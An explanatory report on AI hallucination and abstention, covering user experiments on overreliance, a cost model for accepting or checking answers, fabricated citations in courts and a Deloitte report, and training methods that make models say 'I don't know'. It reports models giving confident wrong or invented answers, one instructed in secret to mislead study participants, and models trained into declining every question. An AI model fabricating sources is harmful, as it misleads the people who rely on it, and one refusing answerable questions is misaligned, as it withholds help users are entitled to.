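The AI did so much damage because it replaced participants' own web searches, which worked better. Participants without the AI said they had based their answers on their own searches about 93% of the time, compared with 19% for those with it. Those with the AI also took longer, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6. The AI's answers included links to sources. Participants who saw these answers said they had used their own reading of the sources on about two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked on a link on only about a third. References can reassure readers who never open them. One participant reported assuming that the answer was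 right if a link's title agreed with the AI.

For two more groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the AI's answers. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". First-person hedges raised participants' overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant change. The next table shows how often participants' final answers were correct in these two groups.

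| | AI's answer unhedged | AI's answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **First-person hedges** | | |
| AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| **Impersonal hedges** | | |
| AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |
| AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |

Overreliance means accepting an answer more readily than its reliability warrants. People overrelied on the AI less when it said it was not sure, but those who saw its wrong answers still did worse than people who saw no AI answers at all.

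The hedges worked even though the researchers placed them at random, which meant that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. When a wrong answer had no hedge, participants in the first-person group still did better than people who never saw hedges (43.6% compared with 33.0%). Perhaps seeing some hedged answers made them warier of the system as a whole. Hedges should help more if they mark the answers that are more likely to be wrong, because readers would then distrust fewer correct ones.

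But participants were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. It scored 2.91 on a five-point scale of willingness to use it, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One participant called it "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Companies that want people to return therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though these helped participants most.

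Readers must also work out what a hedge means. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability, to follow a rule against giving medical advice, or to make the system seem human. Someone who reads "I'm not sure" as legal boilerplate won't see it as a reason to check the answer.

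People trained in a field don't always check a model's answers. Kim and colleagues cite a lawyer who put fake court opinions from ChatGPT into a legal brief in 2023. He could have looked up the cases, which most lay readers would not know how to do.

### How people signal their limits

A doctor who is unsure may pause, go back over the history, look something up or phone a colleague, which gives the patient signs of doubt beyond the doctor's words. A model's reply usually comes in the same even prose whether the fact appeared in its training data many times or never. Some models take longer over some questions, but a user can't tell whether the delay reflects doubt or just a longer calculation.

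Credentials also show the limits of someone's expertise. A cardiologist's title gives patients a reason to trust her about hearts but not about tax. A chatbot answers questions on both in the same tone, although its accuracy can differ a good deal between subjects. One impressive answer is also weaker evidence that the next will be right than it would be from a person, since a model that can explain a theorem may still miscount the letters in a word.

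A referral is the clearest sign that a doctor doesn't have the answer, because the patient leaves with another doctor's name instead. Models seldom send people elsewhere unless something prompts them to. A web search can turn up sources that disagree, but Marcoccia and colleagues point out that a chatbot gives a single decisive answer, which removes the friction that might make a user stop and think.

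Human signals of doubt are unreliable, since some experts feel none when they are wrong and others hide it. To measure how much it matters that chatbots lack these signals, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong answers, one from a specialist in person and the other from a chatbot, and compare how many people in each group noticed.

### Film questions with bad advice

An answer from an AI also affects whether people decline to answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about films, such as what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose small visual details that online text seldom describes, so that their AI, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always answer incorrectly. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know".

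In Study 1a, half the participants could send each question to the live model. The tool failed on about 10% of requests, so in Study 1b and all later studies the researchers showed one of three answers the model had given earlier. In Studies 2 and 3, participants again chose whether to ask. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question. Studies 2 to 4 divided participants into paid and unpaid groups. The paid groups gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

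Each cell in the table gives the figure without AI, then the figure with AI. The last column follows from the other two.

| | Abstained | Correct | Abstention rate when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% → 6% | not reported | |
| Study 1b | 44% → 3% | not reported | |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 24% → 2% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 32% → 2% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 44% → 2% |
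| Study 3, paid | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | 56% → 9% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 47% → 1% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | 54% → 8% |

Without AI, the unpaid participants abstained on 24% to 47% of the questions they didn't get right. With AI, they abstained on 1% or 2%, a lower rate than that of almost any leading model on AA-Omniscience. The experts who took the biology and medical tests abstained about as often as the participants without AI, although their questions were very different.

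The AI's answers replaced correct answers as well as abstentions, so they did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Among unpaid participants in Study 2, wrong answers rose from 55% to 89% of all responses. About 16 of those 34 percentage points came from people who would otherwise have abstained, and about 18 from people who would otherwise have been right.

The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, barely better, if at all, than someone who copied every answer. One of the three stock answers about the turtle said that it was green, which the researchers accepted. One of those about the football kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* said white with blue trim, and the researchers accepted "white". Copying every answer would have scored 6%, or 11% if the kit answer counted as correct.

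In Study 2, the only study to measure confidence, unpaid participants were more confident with AI but less accurate. Without AI, they rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, close to the 28% they got right. With AI, they rated it at 75.9 and got 10% right. Abstention in Study 2 fell from 17% to 1%. The larger fall, from 44% to 3%, was in Study 1b, which did not measure confidence.

The result resembles older evidence, cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, that people who search the internet overrate how well they can explain things. The information those people searched for existed, whereas these participants drew confidence from answers that were mostly false.

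### Payment and unrequested advice

The researchers expected payment to make people abstain more often and AI to weaken this effect, but they found no such weakening in any of the three studies. With AI available, payment raised abstention from 2% to 8% in Study 3 and from 1% to 7% in Study 4, about the same percentage-point increase as without AI. In Study 2, where participants saw the payment rule only once, payment made almost no difference.

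Payment did make people rely less on the AI. In Study 2 they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3 on 4.5 instead of 5.3. Among those with AI, the share of correct answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies. In Study 4 it rose from 7% to 14%.

Even so, paid participants would have done far better to ignore the advice. In Study 4, those with AI answered about 14% of the questions correctly and 79% wrongly, which at 10 cents a question meant an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions. Participants without AI lost about 4 cents, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. These sums are small, although the basic payment was only 30 pence. A larger penalty, or one to their reputation, might have had more effect.

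Unrequested advice reduced abstention as much as advice people asked for. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and writing and office software offers suggestions unprompted, so even people who never chose to consult an AI may be less likely to notice that they don't know something. Each participant in Study 4 saw only six questions, so the study can't show whether people would learn to ignore such advice as they got used to it.

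### Was it reasonable to believe the AI?

Whether it was sensible for participants to delegate to the AI depends on what they could have known at the time. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in abstention cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But nobody told participants that the AI was poor at these questions, and they got no feedback. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the car in *Like a Cat on a Highway* but were often right on the others. It would therefore have been reasonable for a participant to assume that the AI in the survey was as good as the one on her phone.

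The scoring also favoured answering. Unpaid participants lost nothing by giving a doubtful answer, and the AI gave one to people who had none of their own. In the paid groups, answering was worthwhile if participants were more than 50% confident. Average confidence in the paid AI group of Study 2 was 73.5, so most answers presumably passed that threshold. These participants trusted the AI too much, but given that trust, they were right to answer.

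The researchers counted blank replies and random typing as abstentions, along with "I don't know", which may also exaggerate the change in judgement. Some people without AI may have left a box empty because they couldn't be bothered to think, and such people could simply copy an answer if one were on the screen.

The effect of payment is the best evidence that participants could have been more careful. Payment changes how sure a person should be before answering, but not which of two answers is more likely to be true. Paid and unpaid participants received the same advice, yet the paid ones got more questions right. They must have thought harder, trusted their own memories more or looked the answers up, but the researchers did not record which. So at least some unpaid participants accepted answers they could have improved on, probably because 30 pence for the whole survey gave them little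 reason to try.

Some of the stock answers also contained errors that a participant could have noticed. One gave the *Beckham* team's name as "The Hustlers" instead of the Hounslow Harriers, and another listed Monica Bellucci in a role that Paola Cortellesi plays. Anyone who had seen the films recently might have become suspicious, but to most participants these details would have made the answers look well informed.

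Marcoccia and colleagues find the deference striking because people usually give too little weight to advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion. That comparison is less informative about people who start with no opinion, as many presumably did with the turtle. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right. If it does, deferring to the AI would often be useful, and the harm in these experiments would come from the poor advice.

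### Mistakes that people could have checked

Accepting a wrong answer is harder to excuse when people could have solved the problem themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven short reasoning problems, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind and a right one that takes some thought. Participants could consult a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a confident explanation.

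In the first of three experiments, people without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who could consult it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for people without AI, and those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

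Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with little scrutiny, as distinct from using a tool to assist one's own thinking. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the AI's harm than the 80% figure, which overstates how many errors it caused. The AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and over half of the answers from people without AI were wrong. Some participants would therefore have given the same wrong answer anyway, perhaps especially those who chose to consult the AI.

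Access to an AI that was wrong about half of the time slightly improved these participants' accuracy. The average of 71.0% and 31.5% is about 51%, five points higher than people managed alone. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an AI that was also right half of the time lowered accuracy by ten points. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues' participants would otherwise have searched the web and found the right answer about three-quarters of the time, whereas Shaw and Nave's had only their own reasoning, which was wrong more than half of the time.

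In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and told them after every problem whether they had been right. Unlike the film participants, these people could discover that the AI made mistakes. They rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Since the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

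Even this group followed most of the wrong answers, on problems they could have checked with a pencil. Across the whole third experiment, participants using AI were about equally confident whether its answer was right or wrong. Participants' ignorance of the AI's faults is a reasonable explanation for the film experiments, but these results show that it explains only part of the problem. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best strategy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

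Shaw and Nave did not measure abstention, and neither they nor Marcoccia and colleagues tested an AI that sometimes says "I don't know". All 18 stock answers about the films were definite. The closest evidence comes from accidental failures in Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 1a, where the tool failed on about 10% of requests. Participants abstained in 6.4% of replies in that study, compared with 2.6% in Study 1b, where the tool always answered. People with no AI abstained 36% of the time. If people whose requests failed did the same, the failures would add 3.6 points, almost all of the 3.8-point difference. The two studies used different participants and the difference is small, so it may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people still abstain when the AI gives them no answer.

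## When is it reasonable to rely on an answerer that seldom says "I don't know"?

An answerer that never says "I don't know" can still be safe to rely on if it knows nearly everything people ask it. If it gets 98 of 100 questions right and guesses wrong on the other two, its hallucination rate is 100%, but only 2% of its answers are wrong. Readers need to know how likely an answer is to be wrong, which depends on both the answerer's accuracy and its hallucination rate.

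### How many of the answers are wrong

A model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h gets a share (1 − a)h of all the questions wrong. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the share of its answers that are wrong is therefore

(1 − a)h / (a + (1 − a)h),

which is one minus its precision.

On the current version of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so about 24% of its answers were wrong (0.22/(0.68 + 0.22)). Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer far more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model got 50% of the questions right on the first version of the test and had a hallucination rate of 15%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 15% of the remaining questions. That is 7.5% of all questions, so 13% of its answers were wrong (0.075/0.575), compared with 26% of Fable 5.1's on the same version. Argon's hallucination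 rate on the current version is 4%. If its accuracy there is between 40% and 50%, about 5% of its answers are wrong.

These questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer them without search tools. Most people ask easier questions, and many chatbots can search the web, so the share of wrong answers in everyday use should be much lower. But legal research tools that retrieve sources before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

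Experts sometimes get hard questions wrong too. On the laboratory biology tasks, about 17% of the answers that experts chose to give were wrong (14.8 out of 88).

### Accept, check or ask someone else

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong. Count the benefit of acting on a right answer as 1 point, and let k be the number of points lost by acting on a wrong one, both compared with having no answer. Someone who accepts the answer without checking gains on average

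(1 − e) − ek,

which is positive when e < 1/(1 + k). This is the same rule that tells an answerer when to speak, applied by the listener. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the listener should accept an answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in six.

Now suppose the user can check the answer at a cost of c points, and that the check catches a wrong answer with probability d and never rejects a right one. The average gain becomes

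(1 − e) − e(1 − d)k − c.

Checking an answer is better than accepting it unchecked when edk > c, meaning that errors are common, harmful and easy to catch, relative to the effort of checking. But a poor check can be better than no check and still leave the user worse off than ignoring the answer. If using the answer is worse than ignoring it, with or without a check, the user is better off asking someone else or going without an answer.

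Reading an answer carefully is usually a poor way to check it. In the experiments on trust, people who judged answers by their explanations could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. A useful check relies on something outside the answer, such as the original source, a calculation or a person who knows the subject.

An average error rate is only a starting point for judging a particular answer. A user who asks about an obscure statute should assume a higher chance of error than one who asks for a capital city.

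### Who gains most from an abstention

The next table applies this to the results on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 67.2 right answers and 23.8 wrong ones, and Argon gave 50 right and 7.5 wrong. Partly correct answers and replies of "I don't know" score zero. A user loses five points for acting on a wrong answer and a tenth of a point for checking an answer. The users and both deductions are invented.

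| Points per 100 questions, approximately | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| User who accepts every answer | −52 | 13 |
| User who checks and catches 20% of errors | −37 | 14 |
| User who checks and catches 90% of errors | 46 | 41 |

The last user does better with Fable 5.1, the model that guesses, because she gets its extra right answers and catches most of its wrong ones. The other two users lose heavily with Fable 5.1 and gain a little with the cautious model. Under these assumptions, Fable 5.1 is the better choice only for someone who catches more than about 83% of its errors.

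If a wrong answer lost only one point and nobody checked the answers, the two models would be almost equally useful, at about 43 points each. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on the user and the stakes. If nobody checks the answers, relying on Fable 5.1 does more harm than good once a wrong answer loses more than 2.8 times what a right answer gains. For Argon, the limit is 6.7 times.

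Each time a model says "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, it saves a user who accepts everything five points. It saves a user who catches 90% of errors only 0.6 points, because she would probably have caught the mistake anyway. Abstention is therefore most useful to the people least able to check answers, who are also the most likely to need answers from somebody else.

But someone who cannot check loses just as much as anyone else when a model withholds a correct answer.

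### When a guess is worth having

Some guesses are useful even though they are probably wrong. If a check is certain to catch an error, a guess is worth having whenever its chance of being right is greater than the effort of checking it, measured as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Someone trying to remember the title of a film can look up a suggestion in seconds, so even a 10% chance of being right is enough, and a model that declined to guess would be less helpful. The same is true of a search term that may lead to the right article, or a line of code that the user can safely test.

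A guess can also help someone who has to act and has no other advice. Suppose a person must file one of four court forms today and has no idea which. Choosing at random gives a 25% chance of being right, so a suggestion with a 40% chance is an improvement, provided the wrong forms are all equally harmful. Whether a guess helps depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which is why an AI that was right half the time hurt people who could have searched the web but slightly helped people who had only their own reasoning.

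However, people can often postpone the decision, ask for an extension or choose the option that does the least damage if it is wrong. They are more likely to do so if the model labels its answer a guess.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers could easily have checked whether the cases existed. Courts have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

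That count comes from Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The software vendor Vaquill puts the exact count on 10 October 2026 at 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so it roughly tripled in under ten months.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It misses every invented case that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so the count can't show how often the tools are wrong. Some of the growth must come from wider use, and some may come from judges and opponents who now know what to look for.

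Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who, as Hicks notes, often use these tools because they cannot get a lawyer. In Canada, the share is 83% of the decisions examined, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). We would expect this pattern if invented cases do the most damage when nobody with legal training reads the draft. But it doesn't prove that people representing themselves are worse than lawyers at catching errors, since many more of them may be using chatbots to write their filings.

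In the same article, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court says that filings by people without lawyers have become better written but contain more fictitious references, which the courts now have to check one by one. Judges used to be able to take poor writing as a sign that the author might not know the law. That sign is disappearing while the errors remain, and the work of checking has moved from the person who files the document to the court.

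Anyone can look up whether a case exists, and Hicks describes free tools for doing so. It is harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument, or whether the argument harms the person making it in a way that isn't obvious. A layperson can therefore be very good at catching invented cases but nearly unable to catch these other errors. Finding that every case is real may even make the rest of the document seem more reliable than it is.

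Lawyers could check both, but some check neither. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. By his own account, he had run the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In the terms used above, each round was a check with a low chance of catching an error. After a warning from the court, he filed more false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

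At the error rates that Magesh and colleagues found, accepting a legal tool's answer unchecked makes sense only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about two to five times the benefit of a right one. For most people, the harm from losing a lawsuit is well above that limit.

### An expert report with invented sources

A client who hires a firm of experts is partly paying for someone else to do the checking. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its automated welfare penalties. According to correspondence released by DEWR (2025), the errors in the final report came to light after a welfare academic contacted a journalist, who told the department that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford had confirmed that neither existed.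 Paoli (2025) adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

In a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". If a draft footnote lacks a title or page number and the source list doesn't supply it, the model should leave the gap and point it out. If it fills the gap with a guess, the footnote looks complete and nobody has a reason to check it.

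Deloitte's staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but they and the department missed others. A false reference that was easy for them to miss was obvious to Crawford, who knew without research which books she had written.

DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 on a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, since the AI tools that introduced these errors were used at the end of the work. But references let readers check the findings instead of taking them on trust, and for a while readers could not trace some of these references to a source.

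### Safeguards around experts and models

The department had a contract, a named firm and money it could demand back. Human experts typically come with protections like these, which make it more reasonable to rely on their answers. Licensing keeps out people who know too little, which lowers the chance of a wrong answer. Liability makes the expert pay for some of the client's losses from a mistake. Referral lets an expert pass on a question they would probably get wrong. Reputation gives the expert a reason to take care even when no client would sue.

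A person who asks a chatbot directly has little of this protection. The chatbot has no licence to lose, and one bad answer hardly affects its developer's reputation. It may recommend seeing a doctor or lawyer, but if it does so in every medical or legal answer, the recommendation doesn't help the user tell doubtful answers from sound ones. Courts also hold the person who files a document responsible for its contents, even if a chatbot wrote it.

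People who rely on a model have a protection that they lack with most experts, because anyone can test the model on thousands of questions and publish its error rate. Hardly any patient can find out how often a particular doctor is wrong. However, a model's published error rate may not hold for the developer's next model.

The protections around experts are also weaker in practice than on paper. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented cases keep appearing despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers. Droit-inc reports that 77% of 250 proceedings in Canada ended with a warning or no recorded sanction, although a light penalty may be appropriate for someone without a lawyer. Liability doesn't necessarily repair the damage. The New York lawyer had to pay fees, but his client still lost the case. Deloitte's chief executive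 accepted in the firm's letter of apology (2025) that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

Even judges have let errors through. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order in which a federal court in Mississippi cited a non-existent appeal decision and quoted invented passages of legislation. A law clerk had used an AI tool on the draft. In October 2026, an appeals court threw out a later injunction and sent the case to another judge.

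In most of these cases, a second person with the relevant knowledge and a reason to check caught the errors. Courts have opposing lawyers and appeals, and Deloitte's report reached academics who knew the literature. Nobody else checks the answers in a private conversation with a chatbot. A client who hires an expert should also ask whether the expert has checked any AI output against its sources, because a professional's signature no longer guarantees it.

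### A rescue on Mount Shasta

It can be hard to tell how much a model's answer contributed to a bad outcome. In August 2026, three novice climbers spent a night stranded on Mount Shasta, a California volcano more than 14,000 feet high, after planning their climb with Google's Gemini. The county sheriff's office blamed the chatbot for advising them to bring far too little food and water. But in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026), the lead climbing ranger said the information "wasn't terrible" and that the climbers had made bad decisions.

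The Forest Service's account in FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* supports the ranger. The climbers had also used YouTube and a phone app. They set out at about 3 a.m. with supplies for an eight-hour climb and reached the summit at 7 p.m., although rangers recommend turning back at noon. On the way down, the phone they were using to navigate died and they strayed far off the route. One of them, whose headlamp was packed away to save its battery, fell and injured a knee. More food would have made the night easier but would not have kept them on the route.

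It is also unclear whether Gemini answered its question wrongly. If the climbers asked what to pack for an eight-hour climb, the reply may have been reasonable for a climb of that length. The error would then be in the eight-hour estimate, and the most useful response would have been to ask how experienced they were, or to point out that novices often take much longer. This case is more like the question about the dog's medicine, which nobody could answer without knowing the dog's weight, than like an invented court case.

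The climbers also got conflicting advice from people. At about 12,800 feet they met two other groups. One told them to turn around and the other encouraged them to go on, which they did. Afterwards they said they had relied too much on AI and too little on their own critical thinking.

Whatever Gemini told them, they had good reason to check it, because a mistake on a mountain can be fatal and a call to the local ranger station takes a few minutes. They could also have protected themselves without knowing whether the advice was right. The Forest Service recommends carrying a paper map, enough food and water for a long day or two, and clothing for an unexpected night out. These supplies add a little weight but matter a great deal if the plan is wrong.

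## Can models be made to say "I don't know" at the right time, and at what cost?

Developers can make a model say "I don't know" more often by telling it how heavily errors will count against it, by penalising errors in training, or by having it check its own answers. Each method also makes the model withhold some correct answers. In recent experiments, the losses ranged from about one correct answer for every five errors avoided to three correct answers for every error avoided.

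Early results that OpenAI published in September 2025 suggest that models could give far fewer wrong answers by declining more often, while losing few correct ones. OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

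The models may have differed in knowledge as well as caution, but GPT-5-mini also gained few correct answers when Kalai and colleagues later told it to guess.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues measured how much it helped to tell GPT-5 and three other models how SimpleQA would be scored. They also tested a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree.

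The table gives each model's net score, the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions.

| | Question alone | Scoring stated | Two answers compared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Telling the models how they would be scored helped all four, but for three of them the check helped at least as much. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per 100 questions, while its correct answers fell from 49 to 42. The check works when a model invents a different answer each time. It can't catch an error that the model repeats, and in the study by Huang and colleagues, post-trained models repeated most of their confident errors. The check also requires three replies from the model instead of one.

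On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the check would have lowered the rank of every model that used it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding the penalty for a wrong answer to the questions in existing tests. When they did this, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped even with no penalty, because the model then used it to choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

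Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that telling models the penalty for a wrong answer had almost no effect. They gave 11 models school mathematics, medical exam and graduate-level science questions, and told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns one point, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong scores below zero once an error loses more than nine points, and at 100 points it loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

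The two studies used different models and questions. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and a model may notice a missing fact more easily than a slip in a calculation. The wording also differed. Kalai and colleagues mostly offered credit for abstaining, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues threatened deductions for errors. The two schemes can set the same threshold for answering, and a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested the wording made little difference, but another experiment suggests it can matter a great deal.

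### I-CALM and the 70% rule

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt with three parts. It asks the model to state its confidence, tells it what each outcome is worth, and gives it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If an answer has a chance p of being right, giving it earns on average

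p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is more than 0.4 when p is above 0.7, so the model should answer only if it is more than 70% sure.

The researchers used PopQA, a test that emphasises little-known facts. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess to see how many correct answers it had withheld. These are the approximate results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
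|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |

I-CALM avoided about 32 wrong answers and lost about 9 correct answers. The plain instruction avoided more errors than I-CALM but lost 23 correct answers. With the plain instruction, Llama 3 8B declined 99.8% of the questions, while with I-CALM it still answered 45%.

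But GPT-5 mini did not follow the 70% rule. If it had answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right, over 70% of its answers should have been right, but only about 65% were. Under I-CALM's payoffs, it scored about 34 points per 100 questions. It would have scored 40 by declining every question, and it scored about 45 with the plain instruction. Zong and colleagues don't claim that models calculate expected scores. The payoffs seem to make a model more cautious without giving it a precise threshold.

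GPT-5 mini followed the payoffs only loosely. In a version without the principles, the researchers raised the deduction for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, which raised the confidence needed to justify answering to over 99%. The share of the model's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they instead raised the credit for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points, the share fell to 28.5%. Abstaining then always scored higher than answering, yet the model still answered over 40% of the questions. If other models also respond more to credit than to deductions, that would help explain why Kalai and colleagues saw an effect and Mohamadi and colleagues did not.

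When GPT-5 mini wasn't asked to state its confidence, it answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it was worse at choosing which ones to decline. A developer could also skip the payoffs and withhold the answers with the lowest stated confidence. For the same number of answers, this worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini but worse for the two other models in the main comparison.

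### Penalising errors in training

Training on checkable problems usually gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, instead gives 1 point for a correct answer and zero for an abstention, and subtracts a penalty for an error. They trained separate copies of a model, each with a different penalty.

The first experiment used a small Qwen model and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no points deducted for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a deduction of 1 point, errors fell to a few percent, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a deduction of 20 points, it declined every puzzle.

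A larger Qwen model, trained on difficult competition mathematics, gave these results. Some of the figures follow from others that the researchers report.

| Deduction for an error | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

In the first step, the model lost only one correct answer for about every five errors it avoided. Raising the deduction from 1 to 10 made it lose about 25 more correct answers per 100 questions and avoid only 3.5 more errors. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than seven times as much harm as a correct one does good.

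A developer who uses this method has to choose the size of the deduction before training. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a single model with varying deductions, each stated in the prompt. That model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest deductions, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

A model that says "I don't know" may still answer correctly if asked again. When the puzzle model trained with a deduction of 1 abstained, the researchers asked it again, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Most of its abstentions were therefore on puzzles it could solve with more attempts.

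When a model declined a mathematics problem, the researchers also tried passing it to less and less cautious models. This produced 90% correct answers and 10% wrong ones, almost the same error rate as a model that never abstained. If every declined question eventually reaches a model that will answer it, the models end up making most of the errors that abstaining had avoided.

### When training goes too far

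Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained models on medical exam questions and gave them credit for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and an abstention earned 0.3. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 65% correct and 27% wrong to 48% correct and 10% wrong, so it lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

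With the same payoffs, a smaller model, IBM's Granite, learned to decline every question, which may have been the best strategy available to it. Granite originally got 47% right and 53% wrong, so answering everything would have lost an average of 0.06 points per question, while declining everything earned 0.3. To score higher than that, a model has to be able to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

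Training can also push a model towards abstaining before it has learned to solve the problems. *KARL* (2026) traces this to the common method of comparing several attempts at the same question. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong, each losing 1 point, and one is "I don't know", which scores zero. The average is −7/8, so "I don't know" is 7/8 above average and training makes it more likely. This happens on every question that the model can't yet answer but sometimes declines to answer.

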